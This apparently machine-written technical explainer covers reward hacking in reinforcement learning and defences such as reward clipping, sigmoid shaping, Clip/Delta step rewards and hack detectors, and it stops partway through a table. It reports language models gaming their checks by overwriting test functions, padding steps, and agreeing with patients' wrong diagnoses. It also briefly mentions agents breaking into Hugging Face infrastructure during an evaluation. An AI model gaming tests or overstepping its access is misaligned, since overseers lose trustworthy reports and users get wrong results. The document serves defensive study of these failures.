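# Withholding, shrinking or delaying suspicious rewards in reinforcement learning

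## How a reward becomes a policy update, and how it is exploited

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule turns the attempt into a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more common. Engineers use it for game-playing programs and robot controllers, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models. Its weak point is the scoring rule, because the algorithm strengthens whatever earns reward, and a rule written by hand or trained from examples will sometimes reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

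One family of defences leaves the scoring rule unchanged and acts after a reward is computed but before it updates the policy. A developer can shrink a suspicious reward, discard it, check how it would change the system, or withhold it until someone has verified the result. The easiest way to see where these defences fit is to follow a single reward through training.

### A coding task with a loophole

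Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a simple example of an exploitable reward in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would evaluate its answer. An answer earns 0.5 if the code compiles and another 3.0 if it passes every test. However, an answer may contain its own definition of run_tests(), which then replaces the real one. If that definition does nothing, it never fails, so wrong code can earn the full 3.5.

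The policy is the model, viewed as a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt, which in this task is one answer. The proxy reward is the number that the training system computes, using whichever run_tests() ends up running. The intended reward is the number that the original tests would have produced. Wong and colleagues could compute both because they had planted the loophole and kept a clean copy of the tests, but a developer in ordinary training can compute only the proxy.

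The model exploited the loophole by writing test functions that returned immediately, printed values without checking them, or agreed with its own wrong solution. Some answers overwrote the tests but also contained a correct solution. Wong and colleagues classified these separately from hacks because they would have passed anyway. Any defence that looks for suspicious code can wrongly penalise these answers, since their code looks the same as a hack even though they deserved the reward.

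### One training step

At each step the training system samples 16 answers to each of 16 problems, 256 rollouts in all, and scores them. It then has to convert 256 numbers into a change in the model's parameters. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the general shape of that change:

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters, and πθ(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. Ψ is a number measuring how good the action was. The update makes the action more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

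The formula comes from differentiating J(θ), the expected reward R(τ) over rollouts τ that the policy generates, which training aims to raise. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of J is the expectation of R(τ) · ∇θ log pθ(τ). The probability of a rollout, pθ(τ), is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, the environment's responses and the policy's choices. Only the probabilities of the choices depend on θ, so the other factors drop out of the gradient, leaving a sum of the policy's log-probability gradients weighted by the reward.

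The reward therefore enters the update only as a multiplier. The algorithm has no information about how the scoring rule works or why a rollout scored 3.5.

Raw rewards make for noisy updates, so most algorithms subtract a baseline, some estimate of what a typical attempt would have scored. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged provided the baseline does not depend on the action. What remains after the subtraction is the advantage, and it takes the place of Ψ. Wong and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, which takes its baseline from the other answers to the same prompt. For answer i in a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G:

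A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Suppose that 15 of 16 answers to a hard problem compile but fail the tests, earning 0.5 each, while the last one overwrites the tests and earns 3.5. The mean reward is about 0.69 and the standard deviation about 0.73, so the hack gets an advantage of roughly +3.9 and each failed answer gets about −0.26. If the last answer were instead the model's first real solution to this problem, it would get the same advantage, and the algorithm would reinforce it just as strongly. The rewards don't distinguish a rare success from a first hack, which is the main reason defences against hacking tend to impair learning.

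If overwriting the test had earned a reward of 350 instead of 3.5, the advantage would still have been about +3.9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between rewards. This complicates any scheme that caps rewards. GRPO also gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so the update reinforces the whole text of a hacked answer, including any legitimate code around the hack.

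Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers succeed or nearly all fail. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that problems that only one or two samples solved then count for less, and those may carry the most useful signal.

GRPO limits how far a single batch can move the policy by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities, typically to a narrow band around 1. This slows the learning of both hacks and honest solutions, but over hundreds of steps the policy still learns the hack. Ratio clipping is unrelated to reward clipping.

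Hacking spreads in the coding task because it earns more than an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues put the model's solve rate at around 35% when hacking begins, so an honest attempt earns about 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 = 1.55 on average, compared with 3.5 for a working hack. Each update makes the hack a little more common, so later groups contain more of it. In the standard version of the task, every unmonitored run ended up hacking.

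Value-based learners, the other main branch of the field, train a network to predict future reward and choose actions based on its predictions. They store each transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and sample from it repeatedly during training, so a bad reward can affect many updates while its transition stays in the buffer.

### When an update counts as hacking

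"Reward hacking" often serves as a loose name for any cheating by a trained system. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tie it to a single policy update, which is the useful unit here. Write J_R(π) for the return that policy π can expect under the proxy reward R, and J_R*(π) for its expected return under the intended reward R*. An update from π to π′ induces reward hacking if

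J_R(π′) > J_R(π) but J_R*(π′) < J_R*(π).

An update counts as reward hacking under this definition if it raises the proxy return and lowers the intended return. An update that teaches the model to overwrite tests only on problems it would have failed anyway isn't yet hacking, because the intended return hasn't dropped. It becomes hacking once overwriting tests starts to replace real solutions. This makes the definition slightly awkward, since a developer would want to stop the first kind of update too.

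Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, instead define hackability as a property of a pair of reward functions. A pair is hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no hack exists. If it rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. They show that across all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. They concede that the definition is conservative, because it counts any policy change that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, whether or not training would find it. Still, the result suggests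 that it is unwise to rely on designing an unhackable proxy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a fixed base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic task. A policy that became very good and then slid back to mediocre would count as hacking for Opryshko and colleagues, but not under this definition if it stayed above the base. For defences that judge one update at a time, the natural comparison is with the policy just before the update.

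### Three sources of bad reward

A reward can be wrong even when the scoring works as written, because the designers wrote the wrong rule. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites a boat-racing agent that earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty proxy rewards for tasks in traffic control, epidemic response, blood-sugar management and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured a goal by the wrong quantity, and others measured it over too small an area. In one traffic task, the proxy rewarded average speed, but the designers cared about commute time. Small policies learned to merge a car onto the highway, while larger ones parked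 it on the ramp, which kept the more numerous highway cars moving fast but left the parked car's passengers stuck.

True reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly as the model grew. Proxy and true reward were strongly correlated in most of the tasks, so a strong correlation beforehand is only weak evidence that true reward won't fall.

The reward can also be measured wrongly even when the rule behind it is right. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. For language models, the equivalent is a grader that makes systematic mistakes. In a second environment from Wong and colleagues, a medical chat task, an answer receives 1.0 if it agrees with a physician's and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the diagnosis the patient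 suggested. This imitates a judge biased towards pleasing answers. The model learned to agree with patients' wrong diagnoses even though correct answers received twice the reward.

Finally, the learner may interfere with the process that produces its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information the function receives. They mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could in principle use it to set its own score. Overwriting run_tests() is also tampering, because the learner's answer replaces the program that computes the reward.

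These sources overlap. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function could in principle be written to forbid tampering if the state it reads recorded the effects, and tampering would then be another specification flaw. But the source affects what a defence can detect. A short-circuited sensor may well produce a value far outside the usual range. The boat's targets each gave their ordinary reward, and an overwritten test gives the same reward as a correct solution, so a defence can't detect either exploit from the size of the reward.

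### What hacking can lead to

Cheating on programming exercises is a greater concern if it leads a model to misbehave elsewhere. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) examined models that learned to reward hack in production reinforcement learning, the kind of training developers use for real products. It found that such models can become emergently misaligned, which means they misbehave in ways that go well beyond the exploit they learned. Wong and colleagues, who cite the result, class the experiment among those that had to prime the model to hack, by means such as prompting or fine-tuning, and warn that priming may change how results carry over to other settings. The finding is therefore better evidence about what can follow once a model hacks than about how often models start hacking.

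Wong and colleagues also cite earlier work by Denison and colleagues (2024) in which models went from simple hacks to complex ones. They list recent incidents for which others have suggested reward hacking as one explanation, though this is much weaker evidence than an experiment. In one incident, agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

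### Where a defence can act

Developers can try to repair the reward function. Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), thought this would solve the gaming of rewards in principle, though perhaps not in practice. Developers can also penalise the policy for drifting from a trusted reference, but Opryshko and colleagues say this often reduces performance. Defences that act between the reward and the update leave the faulty proxy in place and the learner free to improve.

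In the coding task, the system can first intervene just after the answer receives its score of 3.5. It can cap this reward or reduce it in proportion to how suspicious the answer looks. It can also leave a flagged answer out of the batch, so that the answer has no direct influence on the parameters.

Before committing to an update it has computed, the system can try the update on a copy of the model and compare the result with a copy trained without the suspicious reward. It can also confine the change to a part of the network that developers can later remove. Finally, the system can delay the answer's reward until someone has run the code against tests that the model had no chance to overwrite.

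## Clipping, capping and saturating the reward

The simplest intervention is to pass every reward through a function that limits its size before the training algorithm computes advantages. This takes very little compute, and nobody has to decide which rewards look suspicious.

Hard clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range [a, b] with the nearest endpoint, so clip(r, a, b) = max(a, min(r, b)). A one-sided ceiling, min(r, c), limits only high rewards. Running-statistics clipping lets the range move during training, for example clip(r, μ − s, μ + s), where μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the rewards. A centred sigmoid maps rewards smoothly to values between 0 and 1. It subtracts a reference reward r_ref, such as the score of an ordinary answer to the same prompt, and then applies σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) to the difference. The output changes fastest when r equals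 r_ref and levels off, or saturates, when r is far above or below it.

Here is what each function does to four rewards:

| Raw reward | Hard clip to [−1, 1] | Ceiling at 5 | Running clip with μ = 2, s = 2 | Sigmoid with r_ref = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1 | −10 | 0 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.99995 |

The same training code also uses ratio clipping, which GRPO takes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit. Neither changes the reward. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, used a ratio band of ±0.2 and a maximum gradient length of 5 even in runs with no limit on the reward, which still ended in severe hacking. A tighter ratio band can help a little. Chen, Zhu and colleagues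 (2024), in *ODIN*, studied chatbots that learn to pad their answers, and gained around 2.5 points on a win score by narrowing the band.

### Atari scores and what clipping hides

Reward clipping became common as a way to keep learning stable. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a value-based agent on seven Atari games, using the same settings for every game. Because the scale of scores varies greatly between games, they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training.

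The update rule explains why they needed this. The agent's network predicts Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and each update is proportional to the prediction error

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where γ discounts later rewards, s′ is the next situation and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. An unexpected reward of 1,000 therefore produces an update roughly a thousand times larger than an unexpected reward of 1, and it is hard to find one learning rate that suits both. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that their fix could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

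Their better-known agent of 2015, DQN, clipped rewards to [−1, 1]. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, pointed out that this changes the objective. In most of the games the rewards lie outside that range, so a clipped agent maximises how often it scores, regardless of the points. A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points, but the clipped agent gets 1 for it, the same as for a pellet. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) adds that counting rewards regardless of size happens to suit many Atari games, which is why clipped agents play them well. Clipping may not suit other tasks as well.

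Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called Pop-Art, which leaves the rewards alone and normalises the learning targets. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation s of the targets, trains the network to predict (target − μ) / s, and converts the output back by multiplying by s and adding μ. A new high score changes μ and s, which would shift the converted predictions for every other situation as well. Pop-Art cancels the shift by adjusting the weights W and bias b of the last layer:

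W_new = (s / s_new) · W and b_new = (s · b + μ − μ_new) / s_new

Suppose μ = 0 and s = 1, and the network predicts 5 for some situation. If large new targets move μ to 20 and s to 10, the normalised output becomes −1.5, and the prediction is still 10 × (−1.5) + 20 = 5. The learner keeps its old predictions, makes moderate updates and still trains on the true rewards.

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 Atari games, and the median difference was 0.4%. Scores on individual games differed far more. In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In Time Pilot, it went for the valuable mothership, while the agent with clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more points over a long game. Van Hasselt and colleagues attributed this result partly to the agents optimising rewards only a dozen or so seconds ahead.

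Clipping still did slightly better in some later comparisons. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games and reached a median of 101% of human performance with true rewards and 110% with clipped ones. Without Pop-Art, the same kind of agent reached close to 0% with true rewards and barely 60% with clipped ones. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later Atari agents mostly switched to compressing the predicted values.

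Normalisation also doesn't fix every problem of scale. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), a standard agent failed at a simple catching game when the experimenters multiplied its rewards by 1,000, and Pop-Art normalisation restored it to a near-perfect score. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.001, the agent stayed close to random play with or without Pop-Art.

Pop-Art is counterproductive as a defence against reward hacking. It gives the learner the full difference in reward between a ghost and a pellet, and it would also preserve the full difference between a legitimate score and one produced by a bug in the scoring code.

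In the same year, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, suggested limiting such differences on purpose. They wrote that "reward capping", which sets a maximum reward, can rule out strategies with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. They didn't expect it to do much more, because a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could still close its eyes and collect the ordinary reward for a clean room, which a cap wouldn't reduce.

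They also noted that a developer might have to cap the total reward instead of the reward per step. A cap of 1 per step still lets an agent collect 1,000 in an episode of 1,000 steps. Only a cap on the total would have limited the gain for the boat-racing agent that kept hitting the same targets. A total cap is harder to set, though, because the developer has to know how much reward a good episode should earn. Once the agent reaches the cap, it also has no further reason to do anything well.

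### The cost to rare successes

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 1, while action B gives 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The mean reward is 1 for A and 5 for B, so a learner should prefer B. If the developer clips rewards at 1, A still averages 1 but B averages only 0.05, and the learner learns to prefer A.

A higher cap does less damage. With a cap c between 1 and 100, B averages 0.05c, so B stays ahead only if c is above 20. To preserve the right choice, a developer therefore needs to know roughly how large and how rare the legitimate successes are, and usually doesn't know this about behaviour the policy hasn't produced yet. Truncated averages, a statistical tool for heavy-tailed rewards, reduce this bias by raising the threshold as observations accumulate.

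The sigmoid causes a milder form of the same error. With a reference reward of 0, A becomes σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and B becomes 0.95 × σ(0) + 0.05 × σ(100) ≈ 0.53, so A again ranks higher. Neither function would rank a certain reward of 1 above a certain reward of 100. The order flips because the learner averages over the possible outcomes after the function has flattened the large payoff.

Now suppose the 100 comes from a scoring bug and is worth nothing to the designers. The numbers in the example stay the same, but clipping now works as intended because it steers the learner away from B.

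### The sigmoid-reward study

Fu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these functions as defences against hacking in language models. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model trained on human preferences scores each answer. They started with Gemma2-2B, a small open model, and about 33,000 training examples from UltraFeedback-Binarized, a dataset of paired chat responses. They first fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on the preferred responses. Their reward model picked the better of two test responses about 70% of the time, so the policy had many errors to exploit.

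They then trained the policy with PPO for one pass through the prompts and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare its answers with those of the fine-tuned starting model. With unshaped rewards, the proxy reward kept rising while the policy's win rate in these comparisons fell. Some answers were barely language. For example, when a user asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy strung together technical-sounding words with almost no meaning.

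They concluded from their runs that the reward used for training should be bounded, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually.

PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and uses its predictions to compute advantages. The argument for bounding the reward is that the critic minimises squared error, so a few very large rewards can dominate its training. Poor predictions then lead to erratic advantages and overly aggressive updates. The argument for making the reward rise quickly and then approach its limit slowly is that the policy should learn quickly while still close to the starting model, then slow down before it gets far into scores where the reward model is unreliable.

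Their proposal, Preference As Reward, satisfies both principles:

r_RL = σ(r − r_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score for the new answer, and r_ref is its score for the starting model's answer to the same prompt. The two scores are close at the beginning of training, so r − r_ref is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Fu and colleagues averaged the result over ten reference answers by default, although one worked about as well.

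The formula σ(r − r_ref) also gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer, because this kind of model learns from pairs of answers by minimising −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

In support of the bound, Fu and colleagues prove that the variance of the return G_t from any token t onwards satisfies

Var[G_t] ≤ 1 / (1 − γ)²

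If every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1, the discounted return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) in size. The variance of a quantity confined to an interval is at most a quarter of the interval's squared width, so the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². The proof is correct, but with the paper's discount factor of 0.999 this limit is one million, far too loose to explain why training was stable. A tighter argument uses the fact that the sigmoid reward arrives only on the last token and lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most 0.25. The other per-token rewards come from the penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

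An earlier version of the paper also claims that the sigmoid minimises the variance of the policy gradient among all smooth increasing functions with values between 0 and 1. That can't be right as stated, because multiplying the sigmoid by 0.01 gives another such function with a ten-thousandth of the variance. The evidence for the sigmoid therefore has to come from the experiments.

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues tested each policy's end-of-epoch checkpoint on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with baseline responses. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

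| Treatment of the reward | Formula | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | r | 0.1 |
| Running clip | clip(r, μ − s, μ + s) | 0.0 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref), with r_ref at the 85th percentile of the reference rewards | 47.6 |
| Running min-max | (r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min) | 67.0 |
| Centred sigmoid | σ(r − r_ref) | 70.8 |

The gap between 0.1 and 70.8 partly reflects when training was stopped. A developer watching the unshaped run could have kept a checkpoint from before the collapse, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best checkpoint's win rate. They say its main advantage is a longer stretch of training in which any checkpoint is good. That is useful when nobody knows where the collapse begins, but it is a smaller benefit than the table suggests.

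The sigmoid's lead over min-max is modest after one epoch but widens with more training. In a second epoch, the win rate fell under min-max and under a method that averages the weights of several reward models, but not under the sigmoid.

Further runs support the idea that the reward should rise quickly at first and level off gradually. Sigmoids without centring did worse. Fu and colleagues also tried a steep sigmoid shifted to the right, which rose slowly at first and then levelled off abruptly. It gave lower win rates early on and led to reward hacking later.

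One of their measurements suggests that the sigmoid delays hacking but may not prevent it. The reward model's preference estimate tracked the judge's win rates up to roughly 0.8, and the relationship weakened above that. At an output of 0.8, the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 at the centre). The policy therefore still has a fair incentive to seek higher scores that no longer track win rates well, and that incentive fades only at higher outputs.

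Results on other models were mixed. With PPO on a second dialogue dataset, Gemma2-9B collapsed to a win rate of zero without reward shaping but stayed stable with the sigmoid. Llama3.1-8B followed a similar pattern, while Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse in either case. The judges were language models, but two authors also rated 200 comparisons by hand. They put the sigmoid policy's win rate at 70.0% and 71.5%, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

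### Why the running clip failed and a fixed ceiling helped

The running clip scored 0.0, no better than leaving the reward alone. Another clip in the same study, which replaced the reward r with min(r, 5.0), reduced hacking considerably.

The most likely explanation is that the running clip's limit moves. Early in training the rewards might average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, which puts the upper limit at 3.5. As the policy finds higher-scoring answers, honest or not, the average rises. When it reaches 6 with the same spread, the limit is 7.5. The clip trims the highest scores at each moment, but it never stops the policy from reaching higher scores over the whole run. In the experiments of Fu and colleagues, hacking began at a proxy reward of around 6 in the unshaped and running-clip runs, and a fixed ceiling of 5 removes the incentive to go that high.

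The moving limit also violates the study's first principle, because the critic has to predict rewards that keep drifting upwards. Normalising by the running mean and standard deviation failed in the same way.

Min-max scaling also uses running statistics, but it did well in the first epoch. It keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however high the raw reward climbs, and each extra unit of raw reward adds less as the observed range widens. The scaled reward never levels off completely, though, which is consistent with the decline in the second epoch.

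The log-sigmoid's weaker result is harder to explain, because it has a fixed reference and can't exceed 0. One possible reason is that it has no lower limit, so very bad answers still produce large negative rewards. Another is that its reference is a high-scoring answer instead of a typical one, so it starts to level off later.

A fixed ceiling works only if the developer sets it at the right level. Reward models learn from differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave their training loss unchanged. A score of 5.0 therefore has no common meaning across reward models. Chen and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they clipped rewards to [−c, c] in experiments on padded answers. Some values of c improved the results, but c = 1 could hinder learning because it removed the policy's incentive to find better answers. They concluded that reward clipping needs careful tuning.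 The centred sigmoid avoids part of the problem because subtracting r_ref cancels any constant the reward model adds.

### Small rewards collected many times

A limit on the size of each reward doesn't limit how often the learner can collect it. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that exploited this. The researchers trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward for the correct final answer. In some runs, they added rewards from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution between 0 and 1.

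The policy learned to write more steps. On a question about the tenth term of a number sequence, it produced steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps shrank to single words and emoji, which scored lower but still above zero, and the whole response received a total reward of 146.42. In the main experiments the reward for a correct answer was 5, so six empty steps scoring 0.93 each would have added more reward than solving the problem.

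Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The Clip mechanism replaces the score of step k by

min(r_k − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. A step that scores above η earns 0, and a weaker step loses reward. Adding steps can never raise the total, and adding poor ones lowers it.

The Delta mechanism pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. In a solution of K steps, step k earns r_k − r_(k+1), the second-to-last step earns its full score and the last step earns nothing, because the reward for the final answer already covers it. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel:

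(r_1 − r_2) + (r_2 − r_3) + … + r_(K−1) = r_1

The total is the score of the first step, regardless of how many steps follow. The same cancellation applies from any later step, so the remaining reward at step k is r_k plus the reward for the final answer. The policy therefore gets credit for the quality of the current step but not for the number of steps after it.

A solution might open with steps scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, then repeat a filler step 100 times at 0.9 each, before a last step that can be ignored here. The total is 92.91 with unmodified rewards, 0 under Clip with η = 0.9, and 0.98 under Delta.

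In the main ablation, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. These are the accuracies when the model always picks its most likely next token (greedy) and when it samples:

| Reward | Greedy (%) | Sampled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With raw step scores, after epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
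| With normalised step scores, after epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| With normalised step scores, after epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Training on the raw step scores left the model worse than it was before training. Normalising the scores only delayed this collapse, while Clip and Delta both prevented it. But together they beat the plain reward for correct answers by only 0.86 points under greedy decoding, so a developer could have avoided the exploit by leaving out the step scores, while losing little performance.

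Penalising length or averaging the reward over it didn't reliably help either. When Gao and colleagues made artificial solutions by repeating steps or sentences, both methods could still rank some of the padded versions above the correct originals.

Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, training with both mechanisms improved most scores, though the strongest model gained only 0.08 points on MATH under greedy decoding. Its sampled accuracy rose by 28 points, but the untrained version tended to produce strange characters when sampling, so much of that gain may come from better formatting. Independent tests seem to be scarce. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists Clip and Delta among current ways to prevent repetition and overlong answers, but it reports no new experiments on them.

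### Pass-or-fail rewards and group normalisation

Clipping and saturation can't make a hack less rewarding than a success when both get the same reward, as overwriting the tests does in Wong and colleagues' coding task. In their medical task, the exploit gets half the reward of the right answer, so a cap low enough to reduce the exploit's reward would also remove the advantage of answering correctly.

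Even when a hack earns an unusually high reward, GRPO's normalisation can undo the cap. Suppose two answers to a prompt have rewards of 3 and 10, with a reference reward of 0. The sigmoid turns these into 0.953 and 0.99995, a gap of less than 0.05. GRPO then normalises them to advantages of −1 and +1, the same as without the sigmoid. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that this always happens in groups of two, because the advantage depends only on which reward is higher.

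Larger groups behave the same way if their rewards take only two values. When three answers score 3 and a hack scores 10, the hack gets an advantage of about +1.73 with or without the sigmoid. In a more varied group, the sigmoid still has some effect. For raw rewards of −1, 0, 3 and 10, the top two answers have advantages of 0 and +1.63. The sigmoid changes these to +0.89 and +1.04, which cuts the hack's lead from 1.63 to 0.15.

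The protection is therefore weakest when every answer in the group scores far above the reference, which is most likely late in training, after the policy has learned to score well. A hard ceiling works better in this case. For example, a ceiling of 5 makes rewards of 6 and 10 equal, so the standard deviation is zero and neither answer gets any advantage. GRPO implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, which also shrinks the advantages from saturated rewards, but only once the gap between those rewards is about as small as the constant.

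Fu and colleagues got weaker results with GRPO. On Llama3.1-8B, the unshaped policy's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while its proxy reward kept rising. The sigmoid run showed the same divergence but ended higher, near 0.62. On Gemma2-9B, both versions showed mild hacking late in training. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the unshaped policy finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81.

They argue that a bounded reward helps mainly by making the critic's predictions more stable, and GRPO has no critic. This fits the results, but differences in how the two methods normalise advantages could also explain them. Their PPO program normalises over a whole batch of prompts, so a gap of 0.05 on one prompt stays small beside larger gaps on others. GRPO rescales each prompt separately, which enlarges the gap that saturation had shrunk. Running GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation would help to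 separate the two explanations, since that version still has no critic but leaves saturated gaps small.

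## Deciding which rewards are suspicious

A hack can earn the same reward as a real success, so a developer needs other evidence to tell them apart. A detector turns this evidence into a suspicion score and flags the rollout if the score exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a detector gives four hacks scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four legitimate rollouts scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.75, it flags two of the four hacks and nothing else, so its recall is 50% and its false-positive rate is zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises recall to 75% but also raises the false-positive rate to 25%.

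The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate rollout. Here the hack scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Training usually requires a low false-positive rate, and two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different recall at that rate, so researchers often report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 5%.

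Detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use:

| Evidence | What raises the suspicion score | Exploits that leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of rewards | Unusual averages, jumps or patterns over time | Those that earn ordinary rewards in an ordinary pattern |
| Observed and predicted reward | A large prediction error | Those that the predictor has learned to expect |
| The policy's behaviour | Actions that a trusted policy would be unlikely to take | Those that use the same actions as the trusted policy |
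| Internal representations | Distance from normal answers inside a network | Those that the network represents as normal answers |
| Content of the rollout | Features that a rule, classifier or language model associates with hacking | Those that look like honest work |

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues made detection a benchmark task after finding that true reward could fall suddenly as models grew. In their epidemic simulation, the proxy reward included public health and the economy but ignored political consequences. The larger policy tightened restrictions before any visible signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, so the proxy reward was high, but a real government might have faced public unrest. Longer training also reduced true reward in an Atari game, after proxy and true reward had initially risen together.

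The Polynomaly benchmark contains 74 policies of various sizes from the traffic and epidemic simulations. One author labelled the policies acceptable or problematic according to their true reward, and left out ambiguous cases. The detector receives a trusted policy and has to classify the others. People have checked that the trusted policy is acceptable, but it may not be the best possible.

The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular steps. At each pause they compare P, the unknown policy's probabilities over actions, with Q, the trusted policy's probabilities in the same situation. One measure of the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

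JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Here KL(P‖M) is the average of log(P/M) over actions drawn from P. The other measure is the Hellinger distance, which for a finite set of actions is

H(P, Q) = ½ Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

In the epidemic task, a policy can increase, maintain or decrease restrictions. If the unknown policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the trusted policy gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the Hellinger distance is about 0.24. It would be 0 if the two policies gave identical probabilities and 1 if they never chose the same action. The detector then takes either the mean or the range of these distances over the run.

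| Task and fault in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon, AUROC (%) | Mean Hellinger, AUROC (%) | Range Hellinger, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Highway merge, area too small | 16 (9) | 74.6 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
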